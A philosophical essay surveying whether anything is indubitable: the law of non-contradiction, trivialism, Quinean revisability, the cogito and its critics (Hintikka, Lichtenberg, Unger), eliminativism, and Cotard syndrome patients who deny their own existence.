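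Aristotle's more famous argument is in the fourth chapter of *Metaphysics* Gamma. He doesn't try to prove the law, because any premise would have to be more certain than the law itself. He asks his opponent to say something, even a single word, that means one definite thing to both of them. If the word has several meanings, we can give each its own word, as long as there are finitely many. Suppose the opponent says "human being", and this means "two-footed animal". Then whatever is a human being must be a two-footed animal, and so, Aristotle concludes, the same thing can't both be a human being and not be one. He says that an opponent who refuses to say anything is no better than a vegetable, and that there is no point in arguing with him.

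Aristotle's argument would beg the question if it were a proof. Someone who thinks a thing could be a two-footed animal and also not be one will accept the definition and reject the conclusion. Aristotle relies instead on the idea that a word means something definite only if it rules something out. A word that both applied and failed to apply to everything would give the listener no information.

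That idea is plausible, but it isn't a problem for Priest, who rules out many things. He thinks that the Liar is a special case and that no human being is also not a human being. Aristotle's argument targets an opponent who says that *anything* can both have and lack *any* feature. To refute him, it only has to establish that at least one thing he means isn't contradictory. So the argument supports a much weaker law than the one Aristotle set out to defend.

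### Putnam's minimal principle

Hilary Putnam once followed Quine in holding that even the laws of logic were open to revision. In *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth* (1978), he argued that it could never be rational to give up what he called the Minimal Principle of Contradiction, the principle that not every statement is both true and false. It is about as weak as a law of logic can be, and Priest accepts it, as has practically everyone else who has considered it.

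His opponent's best analogy was with geometry. Before Einstein, most scientists couldn't imagine any experience that would make it rational to give up Euclid's geometry as a description of physical space. Then general relativity gave them a new physics in which Euclid was wrong, and they changed their minds. Euclid's geometry had seemed beyond revision only because nobody had yet thought of the theory that would replace it. On this analogy, a future theory might also lead us to give up the minimal principle.

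Putnam answered that in this case we already know what the new theory would be. If every statement is both true and false, the theory must consist of every statement together with its negation. On this theory the earth is round and isn't round, and two and two make four and don't make four. The theory predicts that a person's hand has five fingers, that it has seven, and that it has neither five nor seven.

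One objection is that these aren't real predictions, since nobody can imagine them all coming true. Putnam showed his audience a box with a sheet of paper in it and asked them to suppose he had predicted that the sheet would be red and not red. He didn't mean red on one side and white on the other, or red to some people and not to others. We can't picture that, but we can't picture a colour we have never seen either, and "You will see a new colour when I open the box" is a good prediction. We also understand "The paper is red and not red", and we refuse to count it as a prediction because we already know it can't be true. So our inability to picture a contradiction can't explain how we know that there won't be one in the box.

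Putnam also thought that a convention for using "true" and "false" can't explain why the minimal principle is true. If the principle were false, every statement would be both true and false, including "The principle is true by convention". As he put it, you can't make the principle true by convention "unless it's already true".

Putnam published his later changes of mind along with the paper. In a note dated February 1977, he takes back the conclusion. He distinguishes giving up a statement by accepting its negation from giving it up by abandoning one of its concepts. Nobody could rationally accept the negation of the minimal principle, but we might give up the principle in the second way if we abandoned the ordinary notions of truth and falsity. Mathematical intuitionists, for instance, replace truth with proof, and their nearest equivalent to the principle would be "No statement is both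 proved and disproved."

In a second note, from December, Putnam took back part of the first. He argued that if the principle is safe as long as we keep the ordinary notions of truth and falsity, then this conditional must be safe without qualification: if those notions don't have to be given up, then not every statement is both true and false. He also described a rule of inference that lets you infer any statement from any premises, or from none, and held that accepting this rule could never be rational.

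That seems right, but it is a claim about what is rational. *Two Kinds of A Priori Infallibility* objects that even if it were rationally impossible to disbelieve the principle, it wouldn't follow that the principle must be true. Nor would it follow that no one could disbelieve it, since people often disbelieve things irrationally. Putnam's argument also concerns someone who accepts the denial of the principle and so needs a theory to go with it, whereas someone who merely withholds assent doesn't need one.

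### The trivialist

Trivialism is the view that everything is true. If every statement is true, then so is its negation, so every statement is also false, which is exactly what the minimal principle excludes. Kabay gives four arguments for trivialism in *A Defense of Trivialism* (2008), a doctoral thesis that Priest supervised and that Kabay turned into a book in 2010. Against Professional Philosophy's *Could Every Statement Be True?* (2023) takes interest in such questions as a sign that analytic philosophy of logic is bankrupt.

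One of the four arguments comes from a paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then everything is true."

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then, given what C means, if C is true, everything is true.
3. So, by modus ponens, everything is true.
4. We got from the supposition to line 3, so if C is true, everything is true.
5. But that is what C means, so C is true.
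6. So, by modus ponens again, everything is true.

Most logicians conclude from this that one of the steps is faulty, but they disagree about which. Stephen would object to line 4, because it uses conditional proof. Others object that the argument uses its supposition twice, once to get line 2 and again to get line 3. Kabay thinks we should consider accepting the conclusion. Bueno (2007), in *Troubles with Trivialism*, rejects trivialism but argues that it emerges naturally from a view on which languages like English are inconsistent.

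A trivialist thinks that everything is true, including both the minimal principle (that not every statement is both true and false) and its negation. She looks like the perfect doubter because she thinks the principle is false, but she also thinks it is true.

Denying a claim, in the sense of accepting its negation, is different from failing to accept it. Someone who accepts "The train isn't late" usually doesn't accept "The train is late." But the trivialist accepts every claim, including every negation, so she denies every claim without failing to accept any. If doubt requires withholding assent, she can't doubt anything. Kabay observes that she will also take herself to deny every proposition. She will surely say that she doubts every proposition too, but, as Peirce complained, saying that you doubt something isn't the same as doubting it.

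(Kabay uses a related point to argue that nobody can deny trivialism. On his account, to deny a view you must assert an alternative to it, and whatever you assert, the trivialist has already asserted. You can shout that trivialism is false, incoherent and absurd, and she will agree. Priest's answer is that denial is an act of its own, one you can perform by shaking your head, and needn't consist in asserting anything. That seems to be how people actually disagree with trivialists.)

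Another question is whether anyone could believe trivialism. Aristotle asked why a man who says he believes it walks to Megara instead of staying where he is, and why he doesn't walk into a well. By avoiding the well, he shows that he thinks falling in is worse than not falling in. Kabay takes up a reply, suggested by Priest, that the trivialist eats bread and avoids glass because of training, though she thinks glass would be just as good for her. Priest prefers to argue that nobody can intend to bring about something they believe is already the case. The trivialist believes that everything is already the case, so she can't act on purpose. But conscious people can't avoid making choices, so he concludes that no conscious person is a trivialist.

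Kabay answers with a story about Jenny, who believes that Bret doesn't love her and sets out to win him. While courting him, she wants his love so badly that she deceives herself into believing she already has it, though part of her still knows she doesn't. She keeps trying to win what she believes she has. This does seem possible, but it isn't enough. Jenny's intention makes sense because one of her beliefs about Bret influences her in a way the other doesn't. It is much harder to imagine someone in this condition about everything.

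Kabay's other way out is to say that a trivialist might believe that everything is true without believing each thing that follows from that. Similarly, a theist who has never heard of Kabay's Chihuahua, Basil, doesn't believe that God sustains Basil in existence, but is still a theist. Once such a trivialist considers the minimal principle, she can see that "everything" includes it, and Kabay would expect her to accept it rather than doubt it. If she refused, Putnam would say that she was playing with words, because someone who says that every statement is both true and false but won't apply this to particular statements doesn't mean what the words normally mean.

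### A judge who can't decide

The dispute between Priest and Kabay provides a better example of a doubter than the trivialist. Priest thinks it's pointless to argue with a trivialist, who agrees with everything, so he proposes that each side try to persuade an arbiter who starts out neutral. Suppose the arbiter has studied the Curry argument for years and can't find the faulty step. She doesn't know whether everything is true, so she withholds assent from both the minimal principle and its negation.

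The arguments about action don't apply to her. She is sure that bread will nourish her and unsure whether glass would as well, which is reason enough to choose the bread. She believes that she hasn't had lunch, and since she doesn't positively believe that she has, she can intend to have it.

The arbiter's trouble is with "not". If even one statement fails to be true, then not every statement is true, so she can't be sure that any given statement fails to be true. She accepts that the moon isn't made of green cheese, as a trivialist would, but she has to leave open that it is, too. When most of us accept that the moon isn't made of green cheese, we rule out that it is, whereas she rules out nothing by accepting it. Aristotle's argument is best used here, and an inferentialist will say that she no longer means negation by "not".

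Peter uses "every" oddly only when he thinks there are no Fs, so his many normal uses can be weighed against the odd ones. The arbiter uses "not" oddly every time. But she used it normally before she read about Curry, she can explain exactly what worries her, and she would return to normal use if somebody showed her the mistake in the argument. Her friends would naturally say that she had lost confidence in something and then regained it.

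She could also be less thorough. Outside her study, she might be quite sure that some statements aren't true, and fail to apply this when she considers the general principle. That would be obviously inconsistent, but people sometimes are, and a proposition is metaphysically indubitable only if even they can't doubt it. Her doubt might then look like the kind Peirce made fun of, though. On balance, it seems that somebody could doubt the minimal principle, but this example is less convincing than Peter, and the minimal principle is still the best candidate for an indubitable law of logic.

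None of this requires that trivialism could have been true. A possible doubter only has to be a possible person, and what she can't rule out may be impossible. Granting that trivialism is possible would be dangerous. *Variation on a Trivialist Argument of Paul Kabay* examines a modal argument on which, if we admit even a hypothetical world where everything is the case, we might seem forced to conclude that everything really is the case.

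### Giving up a belief for good reasons

Putnam distinguished two things that Quine's slogan "no statement is immune to revision", which sounds like the claim that everything is open to doubt, could mean. The first is that we would in fact give up any statement in some circumstances, which concerns something close to psychological indubitability. The second is that for any statement, there are circumstances in which it would be *rational* to give it up. This reading is more interesting, and it is the one most of Quine's followers had in mind.

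Baumann (2017), in *Is Everything Revisable?*, makes the second reading precise. A person revises a belief when she has held it up to some time, stops holding it, and does so for good reasons. She doesn't have to adopt the opposite belief. Baumann then argues that it is false that every proposition is revisable in this sense:

1. Suppose that every proposition is revisable.
2. Whatever is possible is necessarily possible. So if the supposition is true, it is necessarily true.
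3. A rational person who considered a necessary truth of this kind could have no good reason to give it up.
4. So the supposition itself is not revisable, which contradicts line 1.

He argues similarly against the bolder claim that someone could revise everything at once. Line 2 belongs to the modal logic S5. Mark Colyvan has objected that S5 is too strong for reasoning about knowledge and belief. Baumann replies, fairly, that "possible" here has its ordinary meaning and has nothing special to do with knowledge.

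Line 3 is the weak one. Baumann considers an eighteenth-century mathematician who doubts Fermat's last theorem, and says that the mathematician may be blameless but still has no good reason. It's hard to accept that no one who doubted the theorem had a good reason. Wiles first announced a proof in 1993, and within months it turned out to have a gap. Anyone who had come to believe the theorem because of that announcement now had a good reason to stop, although the theorem was a necessary truth all along. Baumann himself counts discovering that one's sources are unreliable as a good reason. Philosophers have been arguing about universal revisability since 1951, which counts against replying that it is simpler than Fermat's last theorem and that a rational person who considered it would just see that it was true.

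Putnam's account of how a follower of Quine would defend the slogan makes this problem worse for Baumann. The evidence for the slogan was supposed to come from the history of science, where one apparently unshakable principle after another was abandoned, so Putnam called it a "cheap shot" to argue that the slogan refutes itself by being an unrevisable truth. Even if Baumann is right that the slogan is necessary if true, we may need evidence to find out whether it is true, as we did with the atomic number of gold. Better evidence could then give us a good reason to drop it.

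If Baumann's argument works, some proposition is beyond rational revision, but the argument doesn't identify it. Baumann considers the obvious repair, "Everything except this claim is revisable", ad hoc. Neither result would make any proposition metaphysically indubitable, because rationally revising a belief requires having held it and having good reasons for the change, and doubt requires neither. Someone who never believed the minimal principle can't revise it but can doubt it, and the arbiter may doubt it for reasons that a better logician would recognize as bad.

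## "I am thinking" and "I exist"

Peter's doubt about the vixens may be foolish, but having the doubt doesn't make him wrong. Someone who doubts that he is thinking, or that he exists, seems to be in a worse position, because he has to think and exist to doubt anything.

Descartes makes this point in the second of his *Meditations*. He has persuaded himself that there is no sky, no earth, no minds and no bodies, and he asks whether it follows that he doesn't exist either. He answers that if he persuaded himself of something, then he certainly existed. He then returns to the possibility that a supremely powerful being is deceiving him, and argues that even then he must exist, or there would be nobody to deceive. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is "necessarily true" whenever he says or thinks it. Philosophers call this line of thought the cogito, after the Latin version of his better-known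 formula, *cogito, ergo sum* ("I am thinking, therefore I am").

Descartes means that the thought "I exist" can't be false while he is thinking it, not that he had to exist. That makes the belief infallible, but an infallible belief can still be open to doubt. A lucky guess at a theorem can't be false, for example, yet the guesser can doubt it, so it takes a further argument to show that nobody can doubt this belief. According to *Descartes' Flash of Insight*, his real discovery was that he couldn't doubt his existence while he was thinking about it. On this reading he never tried to prove that he existed, since he had to take that for granted in order to doubt at all.

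### An inference or a performance

The simplest explanation of the cogito is that it is an inference from "whatever thinks exists" and "I think" to "I exist." Descartes' contemporary Pierre Gassendi objected that "I am walking, therefore I am" would be just as good. Descartes denied that the two were comparable, probably in part because "I am walking" can itself be doubted.

Jaakko Hintikka found a deeper fault in the inference. In *Cogito, ergo sum*, which first appeared in English in 1962, Hintikka (2021) points out that standard systems of logic let us infer "*a* exists" from "*a* thinks" only because they assume that every name stands for something. Hamlet thought many things, but it doesn't follow that he existed. Anyone who puts "I think" into the notation has already assumed that "I" stands for somebody. Hintikka compares the inference to the bad argument that Homer must have existed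 because he was either a Greek or a barbarian, and he couldn't have been either without existing.

Hintikka's own explanation is that the problem with "I do not exist" lies in the act of saying it. Charles de Gaulle, who liked to refer to himself in the third person, would have been foolish to announce "De Gaulle does not exist." The sentence is consistent, and someone else could have said it without oddity. Hintikka calls a sentence *p* existentially inconsistent for the person a name *a* refers to if "*p*, and *a* exists" is inconsistent. "I do not exist" is existentially inconsistent for everyone who says it. So when Descartes tries to persuade himself that he doesn't exist, he sees that the attempt defeats itself.

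Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, imagines an eccentric millionaire who records his will on tape, beginning with the words "Now that I do not exist". When his heirs play the tape, he seems to be telling the truth. We can insist that he asserted the words only when he spoke them, when they were false. But Mitton thinks this helps to explain why such utterances defeat themselves. Suppose a voice on the telephone says "I do not exist." The listener knows that whatever asserts something exists and that the caller is asserting something, and so can infer that the caller exists. The listener could infer the same from "It is raining." Hintikka's performance therefore depends on the inference he wanted to replace.

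Mitton seems to be right about this. Hintikka's explanation also covers only people who tell themselves that they don't exist, but a doubter can instead consider whether she exists and accept neither answer.

### Thoughts that make themselves true

Billon (2014), in *Why are we certain that we exist?*, borrows examples from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain what is special about thinking. "I am saying something" is true whenever I say it, but it can be false if I only write it down. "I am asserting something" is true whether I say it or write it, but it can be false if I merely consider it. "I am thinking" is true if I believe it, doubt it or merely consider it, provided that "thinking" covers every way of having a proposition in mind. It is therefore a self-verifying thought. So is "I exist", since nothing can think without existing.

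Tyler Burge argued that some thoughts with more content than "I am thinking" are also true whenever someone thinks them. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote his example, "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Whoever thinks this has thereby thought that writing requires concentration. Burge wrote that "making these judgements itself makes them true".

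Few judgements about one's own mind are like this. Boghossian pointed out that judging that I am afraid of a spider doesn't make me afraid of it. Judging that I have a long-standing belief or desire doesn't give me one either, and a judgement about what I was thinking yesterday can be wrong.

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker held that "I think" is "indubitable for a logical reason", since I can't be deceived about anything unless I think. Burge held that understanding the thought is enough to know that it is true. That amounts to an understanding-assent link for "I am thinking", based on the thought being self-verifying.

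### Why a self-verifying thought can still be doubted

The argument from self-verification to indubitability is roughly this:

1. Suppose I doubt that I am thinking.
2. Doubting is a kind of thinking.
3. So I am thinking.

If this is right, then what I doubt is true. But people often doubt things that are true, and line 3 does not contradict line 1. To get a contradiction, we would have to add that anyone who doubts is certain that she is doubting. Billon objects that this is too close to what the argument was supposed to explain.

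Suppose a man alone in Room 12 thinks he is in Room 14. He doubts that anyone in Room 12 is doubting anything. His doubt makes the proposition true, but he can still doubt it.

Billon makes the same point with "Descartes thinks". When Descartes considered this thought, he made it true, just as he did with "I think". But he could doubt it, and in fact he did, because at that stage he was doubting everything he had believed about the man called Descartes. He could also have doubted "The inventor of the cogito argument thinks", since the inventor might have been someone long dead. (His contemporaries soon pointed out that Saint Augustine had used a similar argument.)

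The obvious reply is that Descartes needed extra information to see that "Descartes thinks" was about him, while nobody needs extra information to see who "I think" is about. Anyone can work out by reflection alone that whoever thinks "I think" thinks something true. Billon grants this but finds it insufficient. If I can doubt true things, it isn't obvious why I couldn't doubt something that my own doubting makes true, even if I could have worked out that it does.

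Burge himself described someone "so far gone" that he wonders whether he is thinking, because "my mantra may finally have made me blissfully free of thought". Burge regarded this doubt as mistaken and as a sign of "cognitive pathology". But if someone could make this mistake, then "I am thinking" is not metaphysically indubitable. A critic might say that the meditator means something narrower by "thinking", such as talking to himself in his head. But we can suppose that a friend has explained the broad sense to him, and that he then wonders whether his mind is empty of that kind of thinking too.

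Fred Dretske approached a related problem through the theory of knowledge in *I think I think, therefore I am* (2011). Being in Heidelberg gives a person no reason to believe he is in Germany unless he has reason to believe he is in Heidelberg. Similarly, "I am thinking" is true for everyone who thinks it, but that doesn't tell us what reason anyone has to think it. Dretske didn't doubt that he thought, but someone who looked for a reason and found none could conclude that she had none, and so withhold assent from "I am thinking".

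The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* raises the same difficulty for Burge, that an infallible judgement is not obviously knowledge. Burge answers that people have an "entitlement" to such judgements, a warrant they have by default. Perhaps they do, but a person can be entitled to a belief without holding it, so entitlement doesn't rule out the doubter either.

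### A limit on rational disbelief

Billon thinks that a supporter of Burge or Shoemaker can repair the argument with an idea from the English philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining" could easily be true of me, yet I can't rationally believe it. The repaired argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that I am rational, that I have considered the matter, and that I believe I am not thinking.
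2. A rational person cannot believe "P, but I do not believe that P". So, having considered the matter, I recognise that I believe I am not thinking.
3. Believing something is a kind of thinking, and I know this because I understand the word "thinking". So I believe that I am thinking.
4. I now believe both that I am thinking and that I am not, which contradicts the supposition that I am rational.

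So no rational person who has considered the matter believes that she isn't thinking.

Line 2 is not quite secure. Moore's point prevents me from believing that I *lack* the belief, but I might have no view about whether I have it. The phrase "having considered the matter" is supposed to rule this out.

Even if we accept line 2, the argument rules out only rational disbelief. It doesn't cover people who withhold assent without disbelieving, although it could probably be extended to them, since a rational person who withholds assent after considering a question should notice that she has been considering it. Nor does it apply to irrational people. The meditator with his mantra might believe that he isn't thinking and fail to notice what follows from his believing it. The argument therefore helps to show that "I am thinking" is normatively indubitable, but it leaves open whether somebody could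 doubt it.

Billon adds that the cogito seems certain in a stronger sense than the argument explains. I can easily imagine falsely believing that it is raining, even though I can't rationally believe that I do. But I can't even imagine falsely thinking that I am thinking.

One explanation of this stronger certainty relies on the word "I". On a common view, "I" refers by rule to whoever is thinking the thought in which it occurs, so "I am thinking" amounts to "The thinker of this thought is thinking" and is as safe as "I am here now". Billon calls this explanation and the one based on self-verification "rationalist", because they require only that a person reason normally and understand the words.

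He prefers an "empiricist" explanation, in which the certainty comes from what it is like to have experiences. Seeming to be in pain just is being in pain, and in the same way I can't be wrong that I am having some experience. My experiences also feel like mine, so I am certain that I exist as the one who has them. But David Hume reported that when he looked into his own mind, he found only particular perceptions and never himself. Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, tries to reconcile Hume's report with the certainty of "I am thinking".

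### Lichtenberg's "it thinks"

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, thought that Descartes had claimed too much. When we look inward we find sensations and thoughts, so Lichtenberg suggested that we should say "it thinks" as we say "it is lightning", without supposing that there is an "it" that does the lightning.

In *A defence of Lichtenberg*, Merlo supports him by imagining two communities. The monoselfists believe, as most people do, that a normal human brain gives rise to one self. The poliselfists believe that it gives rise to several, including one that senses, one that deliberates and one that desires. On their view, thinking is something these selves do together, just as several premises can jointly imply a conclusion that none of them implies alone. When a poliselfist notices a thought, the most she is willing to say is "We are thinking."

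Merlo argues that the poliselfists understand "I" as well as anyone. If we asked one of them why she won't say "I am thinking", she would explain that "I" refers to the subject who produces the thought, and that no single subject produced this one. If she also believed that God has only one self, she would understand what God meant by "I am thinking". Like Peter with "every", she uses "I" normally except where her theory leads her to do otherwise.

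A critic may say that she has misunderstood "thinks", because the word's meaning requires each thought to have a single thinker. Merlo replies that we often say that groups think. We say that a union believes the management is being unreasonable, that a court holds a law to be unconstitutional, or that the FBI might have known a set of facts that no single agent knew. The critic can answer that groups don't have *conscious* thoughts. But some scientists and philosophers have suggested that a large, highly integrated group could be conscious. Their suggestion is controversial but intelligible, and it would be gibberish if the concept of conscious thought ruled it out.

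Nor can the poliselfist infer "I exist" from "We exist". Merlo imagines three judges who jointly declare, "We declare the defendant guilty, but I disagree." We wouldn't know how to interpret "I disagree", because the judges are speaking together and "I" doesn't pick out any of them. If the poliselfists are right about thinking, all human thoughts are like that joint declaration.

Merlo believes that we exist and know that we do, but he claims that we can't know it just by looking inward and reflecting. He also sets aside whether experience presents us with a self, and allows that if it does, the cogito may survive. These limits matter less for the question of indubitability, because poliselfism doesn't have to be true, or even well supported, as long as somebody could believe it and therefore withhold assent from "I exist."

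The poliselfist's everyday life is harder to imagine in detail than Peter's. When she orders soup, she presumably says "I'd like the soup", and her friends will point out that "I" then refers to the human being at the table, who is also the one doing the thinking. She could answer that she was speaking loosely, or that human beings don't strictly think, though their selves do. These answers may be mistaken, but they don't suggest that she has forgotten what "I" means.

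*Descartes' Flash of Insight* holds that earlier replies to Lichtenberg have demonstrated that thoughts without a subject are incoherent. Even if they have, people can believe an incoherent theory when they haven't noticed what is wrong with it. Frege worked for years on a system of logic and believed in it until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him it was inconsistent.

Poliselfists and followers of Lichtenberg still accept "There is thinking", which gives a defender of indubitability something to fall back on.

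### Unger's cells and Borges's magician

The American philosopher Peter Unger gave a quite different reason for doubt in his paper "I Do Not Exist" (1979). His argument is a relative of the sorites paradox, and it goes roughly like this:

1. If I exist, I consist of a large but finite number of cells.
2. If I exist, then removing just one cell, as gently as possible, won't put an end to me.
3. So I would still exist after losing a second cell, and a third, and so on, until only one was left.
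4. But I could not exist as a single cell.
5. So I don't exist.

Descartes would reject line 1, since he thought he might be a thinking thing without a body. Most philosophers would blame line 2. If Williamson is right about vagueness, removing one particular cell would end my existence, although nobody could ever find out which cell. Some people find this so hard to believe that they might prefer Unger's conclusion.

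We could object that Unger had to exist to write the paper. If so, one of his premises is false, but the objection doesn't show which, and someone who finds them all compelling may reasonably doubt the objection instead. Perhaps there are only cells, and thoughts that occur among them, with nothing for "I" to refer to. Unger's doubter, like Lichtenberg's, could then accept that thinking occurs but doubt that there is an "I" doing it.

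Billon says that philosophers who doubt their own existence are still certain of it at first sight and deny only that this certainty can withstand philosophical scrutiny. That seems right, but it makes them like Boghossian's Vanna in her first stage, who still feels the pull of the principle she rejects. A person who withholds assent after reflection doubts the proposition, whatever her first impression was. Peirce would ask whether such philosophers really withhold assent outside the seminar. We can stipulate that one does, though it isn't obvious what she would do differently. She might be reluctant to use "I exist" as a premise, but she could still eat lunch because the cells need food.

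Another argument comes from "The Circular Ruins", a short story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. A magician dreams a son into existence, and at the end he walks into a fire, finds that it doesn't burn him, and realises that somebody else is dreaming him. Leibowitz, in *Descartes’ foundation and Borges’ ruins* (2024), uses the story to argue that people can doubt the cogito. Turp (2023), in *The Cogito, Dreamt Characters, and Unreal Existence*, sets out the argument:

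1. I cannot rule out that I am only an appearance in someone else's dream.
2. If I cannot rule that out, I cannot be absolutely certain that I exist.
3. If I cannot be absolutely certain that I exist, then "I exist" is not indubitable.
4. So "I exist" is not indubitable.

Leibowitz supports line 2 with the claim that an "I" that is a mere appearance doesn't exist. Turp replies that "unreal" has several meanings. Pinocchio, for example, isn't yet the real boy he wants to be, but he exists, since Geppetto carved him out of wood. The magician is unreal in that his existence depends on another mind and he isn't the flesh-and-blood man he took himself to be. But he thinks, gives lectures and feels relief and terror, and it is hard to see how he could do any of this without existing.

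Turp is convincing about the magician as Borges describes him. But perhaps characters in dreams don't really think. If I dream about a worried man, nobody seems to be worried, except perhaps me. If so, any real thinking in the magician's case belongs to the dreamer, who exists. Leibowitz's argument therefore seems to need thoughts that have no thinker, which brings us back to Lichtenberg. The argument might still persuade some readers. A reader who accepts line 2 and can't rule out that she is a character in a dream has a reason, though not a good one, to withhold assent from "I exist".

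### Doubting that there are any beliefs

Eliminativists about belief doubt even Lichtenberg's modest claim, if "thinking" means having a proposition in mind. Their best-known defender, Paul Churchland, argued in 1981 that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a primitive theory of how people work. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but eventually concluded that it didn't exist. Churchland thought neuroscience might lead us to the same conclusion about beliefs. A committed eliminativist holds that brain processes exist but none of them is a belief, a doubt or any other attitude to a proposition.

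Critics have charged that eliminativism refutes itself, and Lynne Rudder Baker called it a kind of cognitive suicide. They argue that anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs expresses her belief that there are none, so what she asserts is false. Churchland answered with a parody based on vitalists, who held that living things contain a vital spirit. A vitalist tells his opponent that if there were no vital spirit, the opponent would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise. The vitalist has assumed his own theory of life, and Churchland thought that the critics had similarly assumed the everyday theory of assertion. The critics can fairly reply that the eliminativist ought to explain what assertion is if it doesn't express belief.

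For the question of indubitability, it may not matter whether the eliminativist or her critics are right. If the critics are right, she believes that there are no beliefs. Their charge of self-refutation depends on her having this belief, which makes her view false. On their account, she is a clear case of someone who denies that anybody has beliefs, herself included. If she also thinks that there are no other attitudes to propositions, she denies that she is thinking, in the sense that Burge's and Shoemaker's explanations require.

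But if eliminativism is true, she doesn't doubt anything, because there are no doubts. Every proposition is then metaphysically indubitable, even that the moon is made of green cheese. That kind of indubitability wouldn't help anyone looking for a foundation for knowledge.

Churchland's followers seem to mean the usual thing by "belief", since they know how to use the word. Like everyone else, they can predict that a man who believes it is raining will take an umbrella, but they think a better theory will one day make the prediction without mentioning his beliefs. Eliminativists needn't object to "There is thinking" if it means only that some complicated process is going on in a brain, so a defender could retreat to that claim. But Descartes meant something very different, since he was willing to doubt that he had a brain.

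### Patients who deny that they exist

In the 1880s the French psychiatrist Jules Cotard described patients who denied having a stomach, a heart or a soul, and some who denied that they were alive. Billon, in *Making Sense of the Cotard Syndrome*, quotes a patient who reasoned, "If I had a brain I would think, but I do not think". According to a 1995 survey of a hundred cases by the psychiatrists German Berrios and Rogelio Luque, 69 percent of the patients denied that they existed.

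A more common condition, depersonalisation, involves similar experiences without the delusions. People who have it may feel as though their thoughts belong to nobody or they are watching a film of their own life. Billon thinks that we can use both conditions to decide between the explanations of the cogito. If the rationalist explanations are right, then anyone who is uncertain whether they exist must reason badly or fail to understand the words. If the empiricist explanation is right, their experience must be abnormal. Billon argues that the patients have abnormal experiences but reason normally.

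If he is right about the reasoning, the patients are real examples of people who doubt their own existence. This requires that they sincerely believe or doubt what they say, and mean by it what others would mean.

Many patients who say that they are dead or do not exist seem, from their conduct, to be sincere. Some who say that they are dead ask for burial and refuse to eat. The French psychologist Pierre Janet had a patient, Lætitia, who would end a conversation by telling him that neither of them existed and saying goodbye. Another patient, described in an 1895 report, often had to go into a shop and ask for something to get fresh proof of really being himself or herself, a doubt that Peirce would have had trouble dismissing as merely on paper.

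The survey figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts what patients said. Berrios himself has followed the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers in holding that delusions cannot be understood. If that is so, the patient who says "I do not exist" may not be expressing a belief at all. It is also unclear what the hundred cases have in common. Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead, who studied Cotard's original descriptions, found no symptom that all his patients shared.

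Philosophers also disagree about whether the patients understand their words. John Campbell argued that they don't, since a patient may claim to be dead while he is walking and talking, and may know that nobody will accept the claim. Billon answers that if the delusion came from misunderstanding a word, patients who recovered would realise that they had been alive all along, but some don't. One said after her recovery that she had been a living dead person. This is good evidence about patients who say they are dead, but weaker evidence about the word "exist", since a dead body exists.

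The evidence about reasoning is stronger for depersonalised patients than for delusional ones. Two studies found that depersonalised patients' general intelligence, memory and attention were similar to other people's, with only subtle differences on tasks that overloaded perception. For delusional patients, Billon relies partly on sixty years of research that has found no convincing fault in their logical reasoning, but most of the people studied had schizophrenia rather than Cotard syndrome.

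Billon's explanation of how a patient could reason normally and still reject the cogito creates a further difficulty. Many Cotard patients avoid the word "I". One called herself Madam Zero, and others referred to themselves as "he", "she" or "it". Billon infers that they don't think of themselves in the first person, so the argument that "I am thinking" verifies itself doesn't seem to them to apply. He suggests that when they do say "I do not exist", they may mean something like "'I exist' is not true", which mentions the word "I" without really using it.

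This preserves the patients' rationality but makes them weaker counterexamples. A doubter has to consider the proposition under the guise "I exist", and a patient who has given up first-person thought doesn't. If Madam Zero thinks only that Madam Zero doesn't exist, her doubt is like Descartes' doubt that Descartes exists.

Depersonalised patients generally do use "I", but many of them don't doubt that they exist. A French monograph of 1911 describes a man who "only doubts whether he is", and adds that "he knows it but he does not feel it". That sounds more like a missing feeling than a missing belief. Another patient, whose words date from 1873, said, "I doubted of my own existence and at times even disbelieved in it". This patient used "I" in the ordinary way, at least in the report. This is the best single piece of clinical evidence that someone can doubt "I exist", though we have only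 one sentence from a patient whom nobody can question now.

We can make the case for a possible doubter without that sentence by combining the patient's experience with the poliselfist's theory. A woman whose thoughts have stopped feeling like hers might read Lichtenberg and Merlo, come to believe that several selves produce her thoughts, and conclude that "I" probably doesn't refer to anything when she thinks. She would remember how she used the word before and could explain exactly why she won't now say that she exists. A healthy poliselfist might find it hard to keep believing her theory when every experience seems to belong to a single person, but this woman wouldn't have that difficulty.

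A defender could say that she has lost the concept "I". Campbell has suggested that having this concept may already require knowing that one exists, and Burge that only a being capable of critical reason can have it in full. But depersonalised patients seem to have kept their critical reason, since one described "a constant struggle" between involuntary impressions and judgement. If Campbell's suggestion is right, the patient of 1873 lost the concept whenever disbelief set in and regained it when the disbelief lifted, and so was wrong to remember having doubted "my own existence".

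## Reports of present experience

Billon traces people's certainty that they exist to what it is like for them to have experiences. If he is right, reports of those experiences ought to be at least as safe from doubt as "I exist". Someone who isn't sure whether there is a lamp in the garden can instead say just that she seems to see a light, and it is hard to see why she would ever need to make a weaker claim.

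Here are four such reports, from the most specific to the barest:

- "This is a tickle, not a pain."
- "I am in pain."
- "It seems to me that I see a light."
- "There is some experience."

Someone who makes the remark about the tickle classifies a sensation, while someone who says "There is some experience" claims only that there is something it is like to be her at the moment. The second speaker claims less, so she has fewer ways of being wrong. Other people can obviously doubt all four reports, so the question is whether the speaker can doubt them while she is having the experience.

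### Appearance and reality

A straight stick looks bent in water, but many philosophers think no similar illusion is possible with pain, since anyone who seems to herself to be in pain is in pain. Kripke held that a mental phenomenon has no appearance apart from the phenomenon itself. John Searle wrote that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality", a remark that Frankish (2016) quotes and disputes in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*.

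Billon calls this idea the revelation thesis. He admits that someone could still misclassify an experience that appears to her just as it is. A person who hasn't mastered the concepts could take a tickle for a pain, and a wine drinker could confuse the taste of an unusually tannic Burgundy with that of a light Bordeaux. Billon thinks appearance and classification don't diverge for the simplest features of an experience, such as its being like anything at all.

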